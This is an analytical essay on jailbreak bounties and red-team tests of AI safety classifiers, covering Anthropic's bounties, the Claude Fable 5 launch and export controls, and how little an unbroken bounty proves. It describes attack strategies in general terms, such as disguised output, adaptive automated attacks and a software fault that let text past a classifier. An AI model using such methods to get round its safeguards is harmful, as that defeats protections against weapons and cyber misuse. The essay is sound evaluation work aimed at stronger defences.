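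Anthropic also changed the test as it went along. For the last two designs, it replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with marking rubrics, which probably made attacking easier. It cut the rewards for methods that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from submitting partial successes that would have counted as serious flaws. The protected model changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic thinks the classifiers matter much more than the model they protect.

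No bounty hunter got the two-stage design to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail, but expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks that the bounty hunters missed, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### The repair to Claude Fable 5

After Amazon's report in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier within the 18 days that the export controls lasted. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

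That figure covers only the technique in the report. Anthropic gave no figure for variations on it, and Peng and colleagues' results suggest that variations would get through considerably more often. Anthropic said that researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, but it published no measurements from those tests.

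Anthropic didn't say how many additional harmless coding requests the new classifier blocks. This matters because a developer can always block more attacks by making a classifier stricter. Peng and colleagues controlled for this by setting classifiers to refuse a fixed share of a public collection of chatbot conversations, as did Anthropic when it compared classifier designs. Without a comparable figure for Fable 5, outsiders can't tell how much the classifier improved at recognising misuse and how much it merely became stricter.

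When the new classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's account is right, the repair inconvenienced programmers somewhat and did very little to hinder attackers. Its main benefit was probably to help get the repaired model back on the market.

Anthropic has kept adjusting the safeguards since then. It released a classifier update on 6 August, according to its help page, which describes the blocking safeguards as "intentionally broad". Blocked questions about biology and chemistry now go to Claude Opus 5, and blocked requests about offensive hacking techniques still go to Opus 4.8. Passing blocked requests to a weaker model makes mistaken blocks less annoying, so a developer that does this can make broader repairs.

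### Old jailbreaks and adaptive ones

Mozilla's 0DIN tries every jailbreak in its catalogue on each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 test ended early because Anthropic suspended access, so Hall expected the Fable 5 count to rise.

0DIN sells a scanner that runs this kind of test, so it benefits commercially when people worry about the jailbreaks that remain. That doesn't obviously explain why it would report a falling count, which is good publicity for Anthropic. However, Hall doesn't give the catalogue's size or say whether it was the same for each model. He also blames Fable 5's suspension on a jailbreak that Pliny posted, whereas Anthropic attributes it to Amazon's report.

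The count gives some evidence on whether repairs survive a new release. 0DIN tells the affected vendor about the jailbreaks it buys, so Anthropic had probably heard of many of them before it launched Fable 5. Most of them no longer worked on Fable 5. But Anthropic had also given Fable 5 a much wider safety margin than any earlier model, and the count doesn't show how many old jailbreaks failed because of specific repairs and how many failed because of the wider margin.

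Old jailbreaks are also the easiest to stop. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used automated attacks to pursue 7,826 harmful aims, with three other models voting on whether each apparent success was real. Attacks that applied a fixed disguise to the request almost never worked. Most of the remaining successes came from programs that adjusted each attempt based on the last reply. A catalogue of known jailbreaks contains no attacks that adapt this way, so 0DIN's figures describe the attacks that repairs work best against.

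### How long an expert needs

The UK's AI Security Institute measures robustness by timing how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For questions about biological misuse, the experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier system, because a publicly known weakness could still be exploited. The later one took over seven hours, about 40 times the effort, and required a new method.

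This is the best-known evidence that safeguards are improving, and it comes from an institute with no product to sell. But it compares two unnamed systems that may come from different companies, so it isn't a record of one developer's repairs. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Progress has also been uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of the institute's red team said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Developers have made repairs in the subjects they worry about most, which are also the subjects their bounties cover.

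Results in cybersecurity are less encouraging. The institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify the final version. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, says the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the ones it received, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. This is roughly what the experiment by Peng and colleagues would predict, with repairs that block the reported method but fail against similar ones.

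Expert hours are also hard to compare over time. Testers get better with practice, so a system that takes as long to break as last year's may be stronger. Automation complicates the comparison further. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems". Once a program does the searching, the cost in money may be a better measure than the hours a person spent.

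Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, measures how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four models under identical conditions in July. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each to break, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. The result for GPT-5.6 looks better than the one the UK institute got. OpenAI's repairs may explain that, or FAR.AI may have had less time or less access than the institute.

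### How much of the gain a bounty caused

The two models that held up in FAR.AI's test come from the two developers that pay for universal jailbreaks. Google's bounties exclude such jailbreaks, and the Future of Life Institute found no bounty for them at xAI in 2025. The bounties may not be the reason those two models held up, because a company that cares enough to pay for jailbreaks probably also spends more on its other defences. The UK institute found almost no relation between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack, and concluded that robustness depends mostly on the effort a company puts into building, testing and deploying its defences. A bounty is one part of that effort, and a comparison of four models can't separate its effect from that of the other parts.

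Looking at a single company doesn't isolate the effect of bounties either. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, describes internal testing, bounties and government testing running at the same time while Anthropic's classifiers improved. Anthropic thanks HackerOne for supporting its red-teaming, and UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI for attacking versions of the system.

Some of the improvement came from outside bounties. Computing cost fell mainly because of engineering work, with little help from jailbreaks. Government testers found weaknesses in early versions of the classifiers, which Anthropic patched. They also developed a universal jailbreak that led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of blocking only that method, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The Fable 5 repair also began outside a bounty.

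Bounties contributed in at least two ways. Anthropic trained its classifiers on some of the exchanges that its red-teamers produced. It also used people's attempts to decide which design to keep, since the flaw rates in the table come from people attacking each version for rewards of up to $25,000 or $35,000. Bounties may also have helped Anthropic discover that attackers could disguise the model's output. This was among the most successful strategies in the public test of February 2025, and the second generation was designed to catch it, but Anthropic credits the discovery to "additional adversarial testing" without saying who did it.

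The biggest gain in robustness came when Anthropic let an existing classifier read the question and the answer together. That suggests a bounty helps more when it exposes a design fault than when it supplies another prompt to block. If so, a developer needs a few revealing reports and engineers free to act on them, and many similar submissions add little. The reports also need to come early. In September 2026, Anthropic kept its latest model out of UK pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. UK testers therefore lost the chance to find faults while the company could still change the safeguards before launch.

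Anthropic could measure the value of bounty data fairly easily by training two copies of the same classifier, one with the bounty participants' exchanges and one without. It would set both to the same refusal rate and have new attackers try to break each. It already keeps track of whose exchanges it has trained on, which let it test its probes only on exchanges from people whose work it had never used in training. The comparison would miss whatever the bounty taught the engineers about design, but it would show whether training on the submissions made the classifier harder to break.

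## What does it show when nobody wins the bounty?

Anthropic has twice announced that outsiders who were offered money to attack its safeguards spent a thousand hours or more and found no universal jailbreak. The first announcement, in February 2025, was about a prototype of its classifiers, and within a week a team in a public test had broken the next version. The second came with the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and three days later the US government restricted the model because of a reported jailbreak.

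### The prototype that survived

Anthropic invited 405 people to its 2024 bounty, nearly all of them from about 800 applicants. It chose them by having one of its models, Claude 3 Opus, score their written answers for effort, skill and ethics. Participants had to find one method that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by the prototype classifiers, to answer ten questions about CBRN weapons. Only 183 people became active, which Anthropic defined as sending at least 15 queries and triggering the classifiers at least three times.

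Anthropic used usage logs to estimate how many hours participants spent. It split the two months into fixed blocks of time and counted the blocks in which each person sent a query. It then chose the block length whose totals best matched the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. This gave an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The announcement's "over 3,000 hours" therefore reflects the low end of that range, although Anthropic notes that people may have overstated their hours.

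Participants sent in 113 reports. Anthropic set aside 28, mostly because they were invalid or off topic. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the average answer from a model without safeguards. No report passed on all ten questions, but Anthropic still paid $95,000 in total because the reward grew with the number of questions answered.

The result depends heavily on the pass mark. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on "the vast majority of queries" in a subject, but its bounty required success on all ten questions. Nine reports passed on at least seven and would have won if that had been enough. But Anthropic found that many high-scoring answers had earned marks through length or loosely related material and would have been of little use to an attacker. When it required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report passed on more than five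 questions.

One participant did seem to have got answers to every question. Anthropic traced this to a fault in the surrounding software, which briefly kept releasing text after the classifier had flagged it, and did not count the report as a universal jailbreak. That is fair in a test of the classifier, but an attacker wouldn't care which component failed. Anthropic later said in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that it recognises jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities. By that standard, the participant did find a way through the system as a whole.

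The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, because Anthropic had prioritized robustness over usefulness. A system that refused everything would survive any bounty, so a null result means little without the refusal rate. Anthropic's improved method reduced refusals to about 1.74% with rules covering the same subject, and it blocked more of the participants' recorded attacks than the prototype had. But Anthropic notes that the participants had aimed those attacks at a different system.

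### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then invited the public to attack an improved version from 3 to 10 February 2025, using eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants or teams did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, because its finders had to alter it considerably for some questions. The other two winners' methods didn't qualify as universal. Anthropic had promised two prizes totalling $30,000, and it added $25,000 for the two winners who qualified for neither.

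Anthropic estimates that the 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total. Its safety report describes the 339 more narrowly, as people who had got past the classifiers on the first question, so the count leaves out anyone who tried that question and failed.

The winners provide better evidence than the total. Each needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50 (Anthropic). After answering seven questions, they still needed at least three more hours for the eighth. Their passing answers averaged 4.8 marks per question, compared with 7.0 for an unguarded model, so the jailbreaks lost about a third of the detail. Anthropic suggests this is largely because people moved on as soon as they passed.

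Some conditions favoured the participants. They could use an automatic marker to check whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone building a weapon could find out only by trying the instructions. The marker also made mistakes, but Anthropic calculated that fixing them would have changed the result for only 0.26% of submissions.

### What a thousand hours without a win rules out

Suppose that attackers find universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of r per hour. The chance of finding none in T hours is

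e^(−rT)

If testers find jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour, their chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. A test of 1,000 hours without a find therefore rules out rates above about 3 per 1,000 hours, or one jailbreak per 333 hours, with 95% confidence. It doesn't rule out that rate or anything lower. At one per 333 hours, five people working 40-hour weeks would have a 45% chance of finding a jailbreak in the first week and an 83% chance within three weeks.

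The same reasoning applies when somebody finds a jailbreak. The highest plausible value of rT is about 4.7 after one find and about 6.3 after two.

| Test | Estimated hours | Universal jailbreaks | Highest rate not ruled out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited bounty, lower estimate of hours | 3,242 | 0 | One per 1,080 hours |
| Invited bounty, central estimate | 4,720 | 0 | One per 1,580 hours |
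| Public challenge | 3,700 | 1 | One per 780 hours |
| Public challenge, counting the borderline method | 3,700 | 2 | One per 590 hours |
| Fable 5 bounty before launch | 1,000 | 0 | One per 330 hours |

Nobody won the Fable 5 bounty and somebody won the public challenge, but the bounty was much shorter, so on its own it provides weaker evidence of resistance to jailbreaks. This doesn't mean that Fable 5 was easier to break.

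The results of the invited bounty, which nobody won, and the public challenge, which had one winner, are weak evidence that the prototype was stronger than its successor. If the two had been equally hard to break, at one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, participants would still have found none in the prototype in 4,720 hours about 28% of the time.

Stronger claims quickly become expensive to support. Ruling out rates above one jailbreak per 10,000 hours would take about 30,000 hours of testing without finding any, which would cost $3 million at $100 an hour. A bounty can get the same hours for much less because most participants are never paid, but the developer can't control how many hours they spend.

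### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Less than three months earlier, it had limited a model of the same class to a handful of organisations because it considered no existing safeguards sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to trusted partners for defensive work. The main difference between the two is that Fable 5 has more safeguards.

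Anthropic cited an external bug bounty as evidence that its safeguards worked. According to SC Media, the model's system card (the safety and testing document published with a release) reports about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, with no universal jailbreak and two jailbreaks that worked only on specific tasks. SecurityWeek puts the effort at over 1,000 hours.

Anthropic also ran automated attacks that could back up and retry whenever the safeguards blocked them. These succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. The company acknowledged that most of the tasks were simple and didn't represent real hacking, but said it had seen no attacks succeed on more realistic ones.

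The two task-specific jailbreaks deserved more attention than they got. At a rate of two per 1,000 hours, 5,000 users with similar skills who each spent an hour attacking the model after its release would have found about ten. Narrow jailbreaks were therefore likely to appear almost at once, and Anthropic had said when it released the model that it probably couldn't make any model fully robust.

The first public claim came from Pliny, the jailbreaker who later claimed to be withholding a universal method. Shortly after the launch, he announced that he had "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers on subjects including hacking, chemistry and explosives. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed the examples in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The spokesperson said that persuading a model to continue after it has refused is a well-known weakness of nearly all such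 models, but that it doesn't disable the separate classifiers that guard against the worst dangers. The company also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got past the classifiers to obtain dangerous content.

Anthropic's distinction is sound, since its bounties test whether someone can get past both the model and the classifiers. The usage review is weaker evidence, because an attack that evades the classifiers may also evade the company's later checks. A shared test could settle such disputes more convincingly. For its first bounty, Anthropic wrote ten questions that it considered safe to give to participants. It could give a similar list to anyone who publicly claims a universal jailbreak and have someone outside the company mark the answers.

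### The Amazon report and the export controls

The report that caused the suspension came from Amazon's researchers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Fix this code* that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, discussed the problem by telephone with the White House, and that it remains unclear why Amazon tested the safeguards or when it first told Anthropic. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

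The two sides gave different accounts of what the researchers had found. The government said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's guardrails that gave it Mythos-level capabilities (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Officials feared that hostile governments or foreign military intelligence agencies could use such models to find software vulnerabilities (Republic World, *US Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models*).

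Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the order contained no specific details and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had watched a demonstration in which the model identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find without a jailbreak. Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process, but argued that recalling products over a single narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry.

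Before the order, Anthropic had privately asked Katie Moussouris to review the Amazon paper. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. By her account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code they had planted flaws in. They had the model fix the flaws and then, through several manual steps, got it to write scripts that tested the fixes. She called this everyday work for defenders and wrote, "That is not a guardrail bypass." She also argued that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

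Others in the field agreed. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter, organised by Alex Stamos, arguing that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". In a post with the same title as Moussouris's, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) blamed non-technical decision-makers who had heard for months that models able to write attacks were uniquely dangerous.

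Moussouris's argument has limits because, as Kahn points out, a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to search for flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. After the suspension, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block. The list permits fixing simple or known flaws but not developing exploits, so by Anthropic's own rules most of what the researchers obtained was legitimate and one result was not. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. That shows the failure did little harm, but the classifiers should still have blocked the exploit.

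Politics may also have played a part. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her may have contributed to the controls. If so, even much stronger test results might not have prevented the controls.

The government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the reported technique. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", and warned that the government could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defenders, and Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flagged more harmless coding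 requests. In July, she published a follow-up titled *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*.

None of this contradicts the bounty's result. Anthropic had claimed that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and the Amazon researchers didn't claim to have found one. The government was worried about whether anyone could get particular hacking abilities out of the model by any route, which the bounty didn't address. For Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic instead said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" (Anthropic). If "critical" means what it does on the company's draft scale, this claim concerns harm as well as breadth. It would also become easier to meet as other companies' tools improve, because the scale measures what a jailbreak adds beyond those tools.

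### Why the hours can mislead

The calculation for 1,000 hours treats every hour as equally likely to produce a jailbreak, but real participants vary widely in skill. Suppose 100 people each spend ten hours on a bounty, and only five of them can find a universal jailbreak. Those five contribute 50 hours. If they find nothing, the test rules out only rates above about one jailbreak per 17 hours of skilled work.

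The public challenge shows how large this effect can be. Dividing all 3,700 hours by the four teams that passed every level gives 925 hours per success, but the winners averaged only 50. The true figure for a skilled attacker is probably somewhat above 50, because that average leaves out equally skilled people who failed and anyone who needed more than the one week allowed. Expert red-teamers later found universal jailbreaks in a design that bounty hunters had failed to break, which is more direct evidence that a null result among bounty hunters doesn't carry over to experts.

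How participants are selected affects the result in ways that are hard to predict. Anthropic's screening for skill and effort should have made the 2024 group better than a random crowd, but its screening for ethics presumably removed some of the people most like the attackers it fears, and a confidentiality agreement keeps out people who want to publish. The result also depends on how much access testers have. Anthropic gave government testers direct access to the classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks, and found that longer collaboration uncovered more complex vulnerabilities. An ordinary attacker wouldn't see those scores, so bounty conditions are more realistic in that respect but test the classifiers less thoroughly.

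The choice of questions alone can determine whether anyone wins. In the 2024 bounty, only four reports passed on the hardest question, while more than 30 passed on the easiest. Because a winning report had to pass on all ten questions, at most four could have won. A null result is informative if an attacker would need the answer to the hardest question, and much less so otherwise. Anthropic recommends choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

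The system tested may also differ from the one people use. Anthropic never deployed the 2024 prototype, so nobody has to break it. Fable 5's classifiers changed when the model returned in July and again in August, so the 1,000 hours of testing before launch covered safeguards that users no longer face. The new versions may be stronger, but it would take another test to find out.

Finally, prizes affect how long people keep trying. OpenAI's bounties in 2025 paid only the first person to succeed. If ten equally good people compete for a $25,000 prize that one of them is sure to win, each can expect $2,500 on average. If their time is worth $100 an hour, it makes sense for each to stop after 25 hours, even if the jailbreak would take one person 200. Anthropic's 2024 bounty avoided this by paying for partial success, but it paid as soon as an answer was half as detailed as one from a model without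 safeguards. Anthropic admits that people might have found stronger attacks if they'd had a reason to continue.

### When an unclaimed reward says something about cost

The size of an unclaimed reward can be evidence too, even if nobody recorded the hours. Suppose that finding a universal jailbreak would cost an expert C in time and expenses, that the reward is R, and that the expert has a probability q of being paid after finding one. Payment could fail because a rival got there first or because the developer rejected the report. An expert who cares only about money should take part if

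q × R > C

If capable people know about the offer and nobody claims it, the cost of finding a jailbreak, including the value of their time, is probably at least the reward multiplied by the chance of payment. For a $50,000 reward that is certain to be paid, the minimum is $50,000, or 500 hours at $100 an hour. If the chance of payment is 20%, the minimum falls to $10,000, or 100 hours. It falls further if experts dislike risking unpaid work.

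This argument works only under fairly demanding conditions:

- Capable people know about the offer and may enter.
- They have a reasonable idea of how hard the safeguards are to break. If they overestimate the difficulty, they will stay away from an easy target.
- The developer pays everyone who finds a different method, and pays reliably.
- The finder has no better use for the jailbreak.
- The questions and safeguards are the ones a real attacker would face, and the offer lasts long enough for serious work.

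Anthropic's standing programme meets some of these conditions, because it pays for each novel universal jailbreak instead of only the first. But participants need the company's approval and can't easily tell how hard the challenge is before they enter.

The condition about better uses matters most in cybersecurity. Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that it expected determined attacks, because criminals could profit from the model's abilities (SecurityWeek). If a jailbreak would earn a criminal group $500,000, the group would not hand it over for $35,000, so an unclaimed reward would not show whether the group had one. Similarly, Anthropic's 2025 safety report warns that evidence of a higher market value for CBRN jailbreaks "may undermine the efficacy of the bug bounty program". For this reason, Anthropic planned to look for black markets and count the active participants. An unclaimed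 reward is probably better evidence in biology, where finders have few other buyers.

Wins also help estimate the cost of a jailbreak. The four winners of the public challenge spent an average of about $5,000 worth of time each, at $100 an hour. A similarly skilled attacker with access to the same marker could therefore expect a cost of roughly that order, though the average again leaves out people who failed. A developer could learn more by starting with a small reward and raising it every month until someone wins. The winning reward would be an estimate of the cost. Some people might hold back a jailbreak while waiting for a larger reward, but they would risk losing the reward to a rival.

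### How developers use bounties in safety reports

Anthropic's 2025 safety report contains the most developed use of a bounty as evidence. In it, the company argued that its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard for models that might help people make CBRN weapons. Its policy required testing to show that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to get consistent, dangerous help. The published version is redacted, but the argument runs as follows:

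1. In the public challenge, only four participants or teams passed every level, and each needed at least 33 hours.
2. Their jailbreaks produced less detailed answers than an unguarded model would give.
3. In the invited bounty, no participant found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours.
4. On successful attacks saved from the bounty, the classifiers Anthropic planned to release blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for the earlier system.
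5. If someone does find a universal jailbreak, the bounty, monitoring and outside intelligence should help Anthropic notice it and respond quickly.

The fourth step, connecting the tests to the product, is the weakest. The tests show that the new classifiers were better at stopping attacks designed for the old ones, but attackers who study the new classifiers may find different weaknesses. Anthropic itself notes that the classifiers it released were smaller than the ones it tested and had to refuse fewer harmless requests, that real attackers might need answers to easier questions, and that jailbreakers would learn to deal with such systems over time. The report also says that the later bounty and other testing had revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks" and that Anthropic had a remedy for each.

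Anthropic drew a cautious conclusion from this evidence. It predicted that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available online on no more than one day in five to ten, which allows for at most 36 to 73 days a year. It didn't claim that its safeguards were unbreakable. This is a good way to state a safety claim because it can turn out to be wrong. To test it, outsiders would need a yearly count of those days and an agreed definition of "highly effective".

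Anthropic used a null result less carefully in its statement of 12 June 2026, which defended Fable 5 by citing thousands of hours of testing. The company conceded that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, but it didn't say what rate of discovery the tests could rule out. A figure such as "less than one per 333 hours" would have been more informative than "no universal jailbreak", but much less reassuring.

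### What outsiders would need to check a null result

Anthropic's paper on the 2024 bounty shows that a developer can publish most of the necessary information without revealing a working jailbreak.

The developer should publish the estimated total hours that participants spent, with its margin of error, and how those hours were distributed among them. Twenty experts spending 50 hours each is different evidence from a thousand people trying for an hour, though both total 1,000 hours. Anthropic published the margin of error for the 2024 bounty and the minimum and average time that the 2025 winners needed. The minimum and average time spent by skilled people who failed would show whether those winners were typical.

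Outsiders need to know how many people applied, how many the developer admitted and why, how many were active, and how much experience they had. Anthropic reported all of this for the 2024 bounty. With the number of active people at each experience level, a reader could calculate a separate limit for experienced hunters, which would be more relevant to a serious attacker than the limit for everyone.

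The developer should say how many reports it rejected, why, and how close each came to winning. In 2024, a software fault let one person through, and readers know this only because Anthropic disclosed a report it had decided not to count. They can therefore disagree with that decision. If Anthropic had published only "no universal jailbreak", it would have hidden the most serious failure of the test.

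The developer should name the version that people attacked, state how many harmless requests that version refused, and list any later changes to it. After a substantial change, the developer should repeat the test or stop citing the old result. For each successful attack, it could also report when it made the fix and whether the original finder, or someone else outside the company, had tried to get around it.

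A developer should also announce a bounty's length, questions and pass mark before it starts, and publish the result whatever it is. Suppose that skilled attackers would find a universal jailbreak once per 1,000 hours on average. A company that ran five tests of 1,000 hours each would have a 90% chance of at least one with no winner. If it cited only that test, its claim would be true but would leave out the evidence that the safeguards could be broken.
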